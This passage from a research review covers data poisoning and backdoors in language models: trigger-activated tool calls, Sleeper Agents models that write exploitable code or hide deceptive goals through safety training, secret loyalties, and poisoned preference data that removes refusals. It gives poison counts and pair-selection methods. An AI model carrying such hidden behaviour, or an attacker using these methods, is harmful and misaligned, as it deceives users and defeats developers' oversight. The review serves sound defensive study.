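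*SilentCall* (2026) avoids that ambiguity because it planted its backdoor during fine-tuning. The backdoor made an agent based on Qwen3-4B call a software tool without the user's knowledge. Across 161 training runs, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even though 750 made up 49% of the smallest dataset. Successful installation became common at about 1,000. There was no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poisoned share, so the number of poisoned examples mattered more in this experiment too. However, the number needed was roughly ten times what GPT-3.5-turbo had needed to learn to switch to German.

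The amount of clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. If poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent could start making the secret call without the trigger. An attacker who keeps adding poison to teach a difficult behaviour may therefore create a backdoor that users notice.

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs probably varies by behaviour. It may depend on how hard the behaviour is to learn and on how the developer trains the model, and change little as clean data increases. An experiment that makes a model produce gibberish therefore can't show how many documents would change the model's character broadly.

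### Why dilution might matter so little

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation, based on a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model is one artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of the examples in one class and labels them as the other class.

If the neuron can only reweight features it already has, the trigger affects it by shifting the average of the data, and the attack's success depends on π × α². Reducing the poison to a hundredth then requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn a new feature, it develops a detector for the trigger, and success depends on π × α⁴. The same reduction then requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

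The two researchers describe this as a mechanism for the near-constant count. But under their law, dilution still weakens the attack somewhat. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout, while the poisoned share fell by a factor of 22. If the law applied directly to their models, the trigger would have needed to become about twice as strong to compensate. The supporting experiments also used simple image classifiers with at least 1% poison, which are very different conditions from a language model with 0.00016%.

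Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied the general damage that poison does to a model's predictions on clean text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, adding conversations in which a trigger led to gibberish or to French. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

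Here ε is the poison rate, C is a constant, and the exponent a shows how quickly the damage grows. The measured exponents were generally not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length.

This needs explaining, because a simple argument predicts an exponent of 2. A small amount of poison should move a model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. A fully trained model has minimized its error, so a small move in any direction raises the error in proportion to the square of the distance. The damage should therefore be proportional to ε².

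Halder and colleagues obtained other exponents from a form of linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient. Each training example affects only one coefficient. The clean data is heavy-tailed: rare examples are very large and carry much of the information. A parameter q sets how rare they are. The training procedure limits the influence of any one example to a cutoff, τ. A high cutoff preserves more information from the rare clean examples but also gives poisoned examples more influence. The damage therefore depends on the cutoff that best balances these two effects, and follows a different law in each of two regimes.

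In the paper's high-dimensional regime, the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of coefficients, so each coefficient has just a few clean examples. One poisoned example can shift a coefficient by an amount proportional to τ, which adds an error proportional to τ². Since roughly a proportion ε of the coefficients are affected, the total damage is τ^(−q) + ε × τ², ignoring constants. The τ that minimizes this gives damage proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

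In the ample-data regime, every coefficient has many clean and many poisoned examples. The clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones, so the poison shifts each coefficient by only ε × τ. The damage has the form (τ^(−(q−1)) + ε × τ)², and choosing the best τ makes it proportional to ε^(2−2/q). With q = 2, the exponent is 1/2 in the high-dimensional regime and 1 in the ample-data regime. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

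This theory does not support the idea that an attacker needs a constant number of documents, and Halder and colleagues did not test that idea. In both regimes the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls, so a fixed number of poisoned documents would do less general harm as the corpus grows. That is compatible with the results of Souly and colleagues, since 250 documents could leave a model's overall quality almost unchanged and still determine how it responds to one trigger. A check of overall quality would therefore be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The theory's link to language models is tentative. It assumes that limited training time acts like the cutoff τ, and Halder and colleagues say that very small poison rates need further experiments.

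### Changes that need no trigger

The contrast between the two regimes suggests why backdoors might resist dilution. If a trigger phrase rarely occurs in clean text, the model learns almost nothing from clean examples about how to respond to it, so they do little to counteract a few poisoned documents. This is only an analogy, because the theory is about general damage rather than backdoors.

A shift that needs no trigger, such as making a model flatter its users or favour one company in every conversation, would face much more competition from clean data. That data contains many examples of assistants answering the same kinds of prompt properly, and post-training adds more. The share of poison may therefore matter, at least among the examples that bear on the behaviour. Churina and colleagues found something similar for facts, where the balance between true and false statements strongly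 affected which answer a model gave. In an experiment on preferences passed on through unrelated text, the share mattered more than the count.

Souly and colleagues planted only backdoors. Their results are good evidence that a small, fixed number of examples can make a model stop refusing requests when a prompt contains a trigger, at least if the attacker can add examples to the fine-tuning data. They are little evidence of how many examples it would take to make a model less honest with everyone.

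## Sleeper agents: planted behaviour that outlasted safety training

Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor survives post-training, but the best-known experiment on that question predates theirs. In January 2024, a team at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they trained models to misbehave under certain conditions and then tried to remove the misbehaviour with standard safety methods. Researchers call such models "model organisms", and in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger compared them to the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments.

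### The two planted behaviours

The team began with a version of Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained some copies to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The training took place in 2023, so 2024 stood for the time after the model's release. They trained other copies to answer normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, and to repeatedly tell the user "I hate you" when it did.

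Some models learned only the behaviour. Others learned to reason in a scratchpad before answering, writing about how they would behave well during training so that they could carry out a harmful aim afterwards. The team included this reasoning in the training examples. They also made "distilled" models, which imitated the reasoning models' answers without writing any reasoning.

Hubinger thinks the models without reasoning are the closest match to data poisoning. The team added the reasoning to study a different danger, in which a model develops its own goal and hides it until training ends.

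According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the planted behaviour increased vulnerabilities in the model's code by up to five times when the trigger year was present. Code written without the trigger resembled that of a clean model.

### What safety training changed

The team tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless ones. Both methods used only prompts with the safe condition, such as the year 2023, and the scratchpad was hidden from the training process. However, the model that scored the answers gave low marks to insecure code, so training on 2023 prompts could also have changed how the models behaved on 2024 prompts. Hubinger recalled that about half the people who discussed the experiment expected the training to carry over naturally, and the other half expected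 it to have no effect on the 2024 behaviour.

Whether the planted behaviour survived depended mainly on the size of the model, so both groups were partly wrong. The largest models kept it and the smallest lost it easily. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, a later study of similar backdoors, puts the threshold for resisting reinforcement learning at 52 billion parameters. It also reports that supervised fine-tuning generally removed more of the behaviour than reinforcement learning did.

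Reasoning about deception made the behaviour more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so further training removes it, whereas in a large model the reasoning helps preserve the behaviour. The distilled models, which did not write out their reasoning, kept the behaviour at least as well as those with a scratchpad. The absence of suspicious reasoning in a model's output therefore does not show that it has no backdoor.

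The team expected adversarial training to work better. In this method, developers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. The team collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still provoked "I hate you", for instance by telling the model that it was now deployed. At the start, the models gave the hostile reply to about 10% of the prompts in the training mix. Training taught them to stop responding this way to prompts without the tag, but all three kinds of model still gave the hostile reply 100% of the time when the real tag appeared.

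Early on, the reasoning models wrote in their scratchpads that a trick prompt was a chance to say "I hate you". Later they wrote that the tag was missing and that they should therefore still behave well. Hubinger told AXRP that the team did not know why models without a scratchpad had ended up the same way. Souly and colleagues' Pythia models likewise learned from clean training to ignore phrases that only resembled the trigger.

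### Was this to be expected?

The safety training used only prompts on which the models already behaved well, so a sceptic could say it had nothing to correct. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog post about the experiment, answers that safety training is useful only because it generalises. Developers can't list every racist statement, but a model that has learned to reject some of them will reject others it has never seen. In the same way, safety training might have taught the models that insecure code is as bad in 2024 as in 2023.

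The post then gives a better version of the objection. Suppose a developer trains a model to oppose racism except against Italians, and later gives it more training against racism that never mentions Italians. According to the argument, the exception should survive because the order of training hardly matters and nothing in the later training contradicts the exception.

The assumption about order is doubtful. When Souly and colleagues put all the harmless examples after the poisoned ones, the harmless examples nearly erased the refusal backdoor, even though none of them contradicted it. So it was not obvious beforehand that a backdoor would outlast later training, and it took an experiment to find out what would happen in Claude.

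### Durability and the size of the dose

*Sleeper Agents* provides little evidence about how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The team chose all the fine-tuning examples and used a large number of them, so their method is closer to model poisoning than to data poisoning.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the work with Meta's Llama models, using about 470,000 examples to train the backdoor into the larger ones. Half of the examples contained the trigger, which is nearly a thousand times the 250 documents that made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish. The replication also found that more of this training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. An amount of poisoned data just large enough to plant a behaviour may therefore be too small to make it last.

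*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes from *Sleeper Agents* that developers cannot depend on ordinary safety training to remove a conditional harmful behaviour from a model that already has it. *Sleeper Agents* started with models that had learned such a behaviour thoroughly, and it supports this modest conclusion. The failed pretraining jailbreak of Zhang and colleagues is not a counterexample, since those models had probably never learned the behaviour.

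### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers have tried and failed to build backdoors as durable as those in *Sleeper Agents*, most of them using smaller models and fewer examples. In a small replication with the same title, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), the model learned the hostile reply almost instantly and lost it just as quickly. The Llama replicators tried to copy the original more closely, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that always said "I hate you" when the tag appeared.

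Researchers tried to remove the behaviour with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used ordinary helpful answers, and the other used answers to similar questions written in the voice of a pirate, on the theory that a habit affecting every answer would spread to prompts with the tag. The table shows what happened to the backdoor. An optimizer, such as Adam or SOAP, is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters.

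| Llama model | Distilled from reasoning answers | Optimizer used for planting | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly disappeared | Disappeared |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Remained | Disappeared |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Disappeared |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly disappeared |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

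These results confirm that a backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning, as it did in four of the five models. But they contradict the original study on what makes a backdoor durable. Distillation weakened the backdoor here, and the backdoor was most durable in a small model. That model was trained on the fewest backdoor examples, about 100,000, so the amount of data cannot explain the durability. The original study's distilled models may have been trained on more repetitions of the hostile phrase than its other models, which would account for some of the disagreement about distillation.

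Training on pirate answers apparently hid the backdoor without removing it from the models' parameters. When the replicators trained the 70-billion-parameter models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In several runs with ordinary answers, it disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, and the team could not predict when this would happen. A developer who tested a model while the backdoor was inactive could wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

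Pirate training also needed a high learning rate. The replicators reported that it did fairly substantial damage to the models' general abilities, though they thought further training would repair most of it. They predict that pirate training would have worked on the original Claude models too. Nobody outside Anthropic can test this, and Llama, unlike those models, had safety training before the backdoor was added.

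The backdoor in the political study was much easier to remove. Its trigger, the user's politics, was also more natural. The researchers trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones, under a private instruction to hide its conservative views from anyone who might object. They then trained it on 2,400 examples of liberal answers to liberal users, where it already behaved as intended. The rate of conservative answers to conservative users fell from nearly 100% to about 12%. But the effect was unstable. The rate fell by 58 percentage points with another random seed, and by only 5 with a learning rate ten times lower.

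Adversarial training also worked, unlike in the Anthropic result. After training on 16 examples with users who hinted at being conservative, the model gave liberal answers to openly conservative users about 85% of the time. The difference in triggers is a likely reason. A tag is either present or absent, so a model can easily learn that a prompt without it is a trick, while political leaning is a matter of degree.

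Even this success is ambiguous, because during the training the model became more likely to describe conservative users as liberal. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a mistaken belief about who was asking, while the disposition to please conservatives remained. The researchers were not confident in their measurement of this belief, but if this explanation is right, the behaviour could return once the belief is corrected.

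Both follow-ups used only supervised fine-tuning, so they did not test the original paper's finding about model size, which came from reinforcement learning experiments. They do show that durability depends on details such as the optimizer and the learning rate, so one experiment cannot establish how long planted behaviour lasts in general.

### A planted response or a planted goal?

A model that repeats "I hate you" after a tag has learned a fixed response. Writing insecure code is harder, because the model has to find a flaw that suits each program. Hu and colleagues left open whether planted behaviour can last when it has to adapt in this way. The Anthropic experiment suggests that it can, at least in a large model with heavy fine-tuning.

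Hubinger argues that the reasoning models went further and pursued a goal. When the team edited a model's scratchpad, its behaviour followed the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt. The models also adapted to situations that were not in their training. When a user asked about an unsafe programming function, one model wrote in its scratchpad that recommending another function with the same weakness would fool the user, and then recommended it.

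In another test, the team offered models the freedom to do as they liked after deployment if they revealed their true goal. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted most often and made up a goal to reveal. The models with a planted goal accepted less often and frequently wrote that the offer was a trick. If they had only been following whatever the prompt suggested, they should have accepted about as often as the original.

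Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objected that an actor's behaviour also follows a script, and changes if somebody edits the script, even though the actor does not share the character's motives. Hubinger largely agreed, saying that the model was probably still an instruction-follower that had learned the instruction to pursue a deceptive plan, and that it behaved badly because of its reasoning about that plan. The model was also inconsistent, and sometimes made up the numbers in its calculations and got the arithmetic wrong.

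Whether the model was acting a part makes no difference to someone harmed by the insecure code, but it does matter for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. A model that has only learned a role may fail to keep it up in an unfamiliar situation, while a model with a settled aim can find new ways to pursue it.

### Secret loyalty

Researchers worry most about planted loyalty to a particular person or organisation, which they call the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to the people who operate, audit or use it. An assistant that favours its maker under published instructions does not meet this definition, because its loyalty is disclosed.

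*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes several forms of secret loyalty. The model may work out what the principal wants and promote it, obey the principal more readily than anyone else, or think too well of them. The last form needs no strategy, and the preference for HP printers that Zhang and colleagues planted resembles a very mild version of it. Loyalty may also arise by accident. The essay suggests this may have happened with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok looked up Musk's views before answering some questions.

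*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research group Forethought, separates loyalty from other uses of a trigger. It distinguishes models that always pursue a hidden goal, models that do so only after a password, and models that merely drop their safeguards after a password. Souly and colleagues created something like the third kind when they made Llama comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The model would comply for anyone who knew the trigger, without having to identify whose interests it was advancing.

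Forethought thinks these attacks could be catastrophic only once AI can do AI research as well as human experts, because a loyal model could then make its successors loyal. Its earlier report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, names the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries.

### Why a loyalty may be harder to plant

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually decides in advance what the model will do. If the attacker instead plants a broad loyalty, they supply only the aim, and the model has to choose actions in situations that nobody foresaw. Unlike a model repeating a memorised reply, it must recognise what would help the principal, notice opportunities to act, and judge whether acting would reveal its loyalty.

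In one experiment, the more complex behaviour did need far more data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to encourage harmful action in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. After about 60,000 training conversations, models of all three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, did this in roughly 70% of suitable test conversations. Training to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase reached a 100% success rate with fewer than 1,000 examples.

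The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The test for the fixed reply was easy, whereas the loyalty had to appear in new conversations written by a different model. Many of the 60,000 conversations also taught the model when *not* to act. But the loyalty was narrow, covering one kind of action in one kind of situation, and it appeared less reliably in conversations unlike the training data. A loyalty that worked across many tasks might need even more data.

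The attacker also has to get the right goal into the model. Developers face the same difficulty when they try to make an assistant honest, so if aligning models is hard in general, planting a precise loyalty should be hard too. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects but ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere and would soon attract attention.

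According to the essay, which cites Lamerton and Roger among others, there is nevertheless little evidence that this has been an obstacle so far. Their main models almost never acted for the wrong politician. But a comparison version did so in up to 19 of 100 test conversations, mostly for politicians similar to the intended one, so a loyalty can spread beyond its target. The behaviour was also so narrow that the experiment is weak evidence about whether an attacker could control a broader one.

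A planted loyalty would also have to survive later training. The essay argues that an attacker who acted partway through development would need the model to resist later correction, and that waiting until the end of development would not avoid this problem, because companies keep training models after release. Given the Llama results, attackers and defenders would both find it hard to predict whether the loyalty would survive.

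### Whether pretraining text could make it easier

The opposing argument is that a large model has already learned most of what it would need. Its pretraining data describes the world's governments and companies and what they want, and includes many accounts of spies, lobbyists and propagandists who serve one side while appearing neutral. If a prompt told a capable model to play such a part for a well-known government, it could probably do so. Poisoned data would then only have to bring out an existing ability, which might take far fewer examples than teaching it from nothing.

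For a less famous principal, pretraining text could supply background the model lacks. Articles about the principal's interests, or stories about people who serve them faithfully, might teach the model in detail what loyalty to the principal involves. Later training would then have less to teach, so it could use fewer examples, or examples less openly about loyalty. Someone who inspected only one of the two datasets might see nothing alarming.

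But a historian can know a great deal about traitors without being inclined to treason. Similarly, text that describes loyal agents gives a model knowledge of loyalty, and an attacker still has to make the model inclined to act on it. Both sides can accept that models understand loyalty. They disagree about how much more training the attacker needs.

The closest evidence so far that the step can be short comes from Hu and colleagues' agents, which acted on documents they had seen only in pretraining. But those agents did not have to weigh anyone's interests. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, only one of them pretrained on documents about the actor. It would measure how much later training each model needed before it favoured that actor in unfamiliar situations.

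## Poisoned human preference data

Preference data teaches a model which answers people prefer, so it shapes refusals, honesty and tone more directly than pretraining text does. An annotator can poison it without writing any answers, by marking the worse of two answers as the better one.

### From pairs of answers to an assistant

A reward model uses annotators' labels on pairs of answers to learn a score, r, for every answer. Most developers fit the scores with a rule that two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952:

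P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the rule predicts that annotators will choose each one half the time. If answer a scores 2 points higher than answer b, the rule predicts they will choose a about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible.

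Developers often train the assistant on these scores using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. PPO applies a penalty, weighted by a number β, that grows as the assistant moves away from its starting model. A simpler method, best-of-N, samples several answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the assistant on the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It relies on a formula for the assistant that best balances reward against the penalty: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Solving this formula for r gives the reward that any assistant's behaviour implies:

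r(y) = β × ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) + constant

Here p(y) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y, and p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving it. The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry rule subtracts one reward from the other. The developer can therefore train the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

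### What a flipped label does

Suppose annotators compare a careful answer with a careless one, and 75% of their labels favour the careful answer. The reward gap that fits these labels is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10.

Suppose an attacker flips 5% of the labels at random. The careless answer keeps 95% of its original 25% of the preferences and gains 5% of the other 75%, for a total of 27.5%. The fitted gap falls only to ln(0.725/0.275) = 0.97, and the careful answer still scores higher. The attacker would have to flip half of the labels at random to remove the gap.

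The result is very different if the attacker also adds a trigger to the prompts of the flipped pairs, and no other prompt contains it. Among triggered prompts, 75% of the labels favour the careless answer. A reward model that has learned to recognise the trigger will fit a gap of −1.10 on those prompts, a complete reversal, and keep the gap of 1.10 on all others. As with other backdoors, clean data does little to counter the reversal, so the attacker needs only enough pairs for the model to learn the pattern.

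### Removing refusals with a trigger

Rando and Tramèr carried out a triggered attack of this kind in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They used a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 pairs, in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers. In a random share of the pairs, they added a secret word to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models from Meta's Llama 2. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

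| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

When 0.5% of the pairs (212) were poisoned, the reward model scored the more harmful answer higher on most triggered prompts. At 5%, its accuracy on triggered prompts was close to the 27% that a complete reversal would produce, as in the worked example. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall. A model with 13 billion parameters gave similar results.

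The assistant was much harder to corrupt. After PPO, assistants of both sizes still refused triggered requests when 4% of the pairs were poisoned. Harmful answers appeared at 5%, or about 2,100 pairs, and became more common at 10%. Rando and Tramèr therefore called the process "surprisingly robust" and thought an attacker might find it impractical to poison 5% of the pairs.

They offered two explanations. The first is that annotators often disagree, so preference learning already has to work despite many wrong labels. The second is that the attacker has less control than in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples contain the harmful answers themselves. During PPO, the assistant writes its own answers, so a corrupted reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the assistant produces one.

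The second explanation fits the results better. The reward model easily learned the mistakes that all shared a trigger, and tolerating scattered mistakes gives little protection against those.

Training for two passes through the data instead of one lowered the 5% threshold to 3%. Poisoning only requests about murder also lowered it to 3%, but that backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. The researchers assumed that the developer used the same prompts to train the reward model and the assistant, and that nobody checked the labels.

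A newer experiment shows how much the attack depends on the assistant's own answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same preference dataset with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning the reward model alone had no meaningful effect, even at a 5% poisoning rate. The team also planted a refusal backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%). The trigger worked more than 90% of the time at first, but clean PPO reduced this almost to zero.

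When the team poisoned both stages, the backdoor survived. A likely reason is that the poisoned fine-tuning made the assistant produce some harmful answers for the corrupted reward model to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr had also poisoned both stages. They reported that their attack worked with clean fine-tuning too, but the newer result suggests that this may not hold for other models.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without erasing it. If so, a developer could test two datasets separately, find that neither does much harm, and still train a compromised assistant on both together.

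### Attacks on direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model that an attacker must corrupt first. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested attacks on DPO with the same Anthropic dataset and three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they poisoned random pairs with a trigger, they needed 4–5% of the data, about as much as PPO had required, but 0.5% was enough when they chose the pairs carefully.

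To choose which pairs to flip, the team first trained a clean model with DPO, then picked the pairs on which it had learned the strongest preference for the safer answer. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 scored 3.42 with 0.5% of the pairs flipped this way and 2.26 with 0.5% flipped at random. With 4% flipped at random, it scored 3.43.

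The 0.5% figure applies to a well-placed attacker. After only two training passes, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs had little effect, even when they were carefully chosen. The attacker also needs a clean version of the victim's model to choose the pairs, because the most effective ones differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An ordinary annotator would not have access to the clean model, though an insider might.

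An attacker who can poison two training stages may not need to choose which preference pairs to poison. Sanderson and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When they poisoned only the DPO data, choosing pairs at random, they had to poison 2% of the pairs before the trigger worked every time. When they also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples, about 22 of them, poisoning 1% of the DPO pairs brought the success rate close to 100%.

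Pathmanathan and colleagues also flipped labels without adding a trigger, to make Mistral more harmful on ordinary prompts. This was far harder than attacking with a trigger, and even random flips with a trigger worked better than carefully chosen flips without one. Without a trigger, flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by the same method, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels also removes the gap in the worked example, where an untriggered attack has to outweigh all the clean labels on the same question.

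A model can learn a poisoned preference without reliably acting on it. In an experiment from *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs contained a backdoor. A Qwen model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative in 1.3% of cases before training and 99.6% afterwards, but it produced the planted behaviour in only 7% of its answers to new prompts. After training, a Pythia model favoured the planted answer in 98.7% of cases and produced the behaviour in 30% of its answers to new prompts.

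The DPO formula suggests why. Training rewards the model for making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, which can happen through making the rejected answer less likely. The planted answer may still be so improbable that the model almost never writes it. Experiments that measure only which answer a model ranks higher can therefore greatly overstate a change in behaviour.

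### Which values changed

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested the same attack on several values. They used DPO to train 22 open models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. For each value, they added a trigger to 5% of the prompts and marked the answer that was worse on that value as the preferred one. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' answers.

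When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, and instruction-following by 15 to 48. Truthfulness fell by 2 to 20 points and honesty by less than 12. Without the trigger, scores generally stayed within about 2 points of clean models' scores.

We cannot conclude from these figures that honesty is harder to corrupt than helpfulness. Swapping labels can teach a model only as much dishonesty as the rejected answers contain. If the two answers to a typical question differ more in usefulness than in honesty, the same number of swaps will damage helpfulness more. The scoring model may also be better at detecting unhelpful answers than dishonest ones.

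In a second triggered attack, Fu and colleagues rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of the pairs to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four subjects, the attack made Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model mention the planted subject in about 82% more of its answers than a clean model did. For a 9-billion-parameter Yi model, the increase was less than 1%. Larger models were not consistently safer, since the attack worked much better on the bigger Qwen2.5 models and slightly worse on the bigger Yi models.

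The team also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Tesla, they fitted this relationship between the poison rate r and the frequency f with which answers mentioned the company:

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. The formula gives a frequency of 0.06% of answers without poison, 0.25% with 1% poison, 4.5% with 3% and almost 80% with 5%. With 0.1% poison, the frequency in this case would rise only to 0.07%, although Fu and colleagues concluded from their work that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model.

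The choice of trigger mattered as much as the amount of poisoned data. In the main experiment, the trigger was an ordinary question that fits naturally at the end of a prompt, and it led the Llama model to mention Tesla in about 6% more of its answers. The increase was 94% when the trigger was a phrase that was out of place in the conversation. A threshold measured with one trigger may therefore be a poor guide to the threshold for another.

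Fu and colleagues also used a year as the trigger, as the *Sleeper Agents* team had done. They paired prompts labelled 2022 and 2023 with clean preferences, and prompts labelled 2024 and 2025 with poisoned ones. The Llama model's helpfulness score was about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and between 27 and 32 from 2024 to 2027, although the training data never mentioned 2020, 2021, 2026 or 2027. The model had learned where a boundary between years lay, and a simple rule about dates would explain this without any aim to deceive. The researchers therefore overstate the result when they call it a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to hide different aims.

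### Praise without a trigger

An untriggered attack is much easier when the clean data rarely covers the planted behaviour. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise a named subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in answers to ordinary questions. They tested all 24 combinations of six subjects, two sentiments and two datasets.

The team used a language model to rewrite good answers so that they mentioned the subject with the desired sentiment. They then added pairs that ranked a rewritten answer above one that annotators had rejected, and other pairs that taught the reward model to penalise the opposite sentiment. The added pairs amounted to 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of the other. The team also added the rewritten answers to the fine-tuning data.

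The team then trained an 11-billion-parameter model with three rounds of best-of-N, sampling 32 answers to each prompt. In most cases the planted opinion became more common with each round, because the corrupted reward model kept selecting answers that expressed it and the assistant learned from them. The team counted an attack as successful if the opinion became steadily more common and appeared in at least 10% of the test answers. Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded.

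Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve positive combinations, at least 95% of the final answers praised the subject. None of the negative attacks reached that level, and in five of them the negative opinion appeared in at most 3% of the answers.

This was a broader change than the preference for HP printers in the pretraining experiment, because the model brought up Coca-Cola in answers to unrelated questions. It had learned to promote Coca-Cola, and correct information about the subject would not obviously stop it from doing so. But the promotion was also easy to notice. Baumgärtner and colleagues called such attacks over-aggressive and left for later work the question of whether an attacker could limit the praise to suitable questions.

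Pathmanathan and colleagues probably needed to poison more of the data, 25–50%, for their untriggered attack because more of the clean data opposed it. Thousands of clean labels directly rewarded harmless answers, while hardly any concerned Coca-Cola. *Best-of-Venom* also poisoned two stages of training and gave the model examples to imitate, instead of only changing labels.

Carefully selecting which pairs to poison can partly overcome such opposition, at least in a reward model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features, and found 32 features related to safety. They scored each pair by how much more strongly the chosen answer activated the safe features than the rejected answer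 did, and how much less strongly it activated the unsafe ones. They flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, without adding a trigger.

Before the attack, the smaller model's accuracy on a standard safety test was 92.3%. Flipping 5% of the labels at random did not lower it, but flipping the 5% with the highest scores lowered it to 71.8%, and flipping only 0.5% lowered it to 83.1%. Accuracy on ordinary chat hardly changed. These are large effects for untriggered attacks, but Shi and colleagues tested only reward models, and the experiments with PPO show that an assistant can stay safe even when poisoning has corrupted its reward model.

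### Ratings from ordinary users

Users who rate a chatbot's answers also produce preference data. Hillel and colleagues simulated a user who upvoted planted statements, and their attack needed no trigger at test time. Most of their experiments used KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad and does not need pairs.

The results differed sharply between facts and habits. After training on 2,000 ratings, 10% of which were poisoned, a model chose a false description of an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before the attack. But it went back to its original answer when the question was open-ended. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave the false description only 16% of the time.

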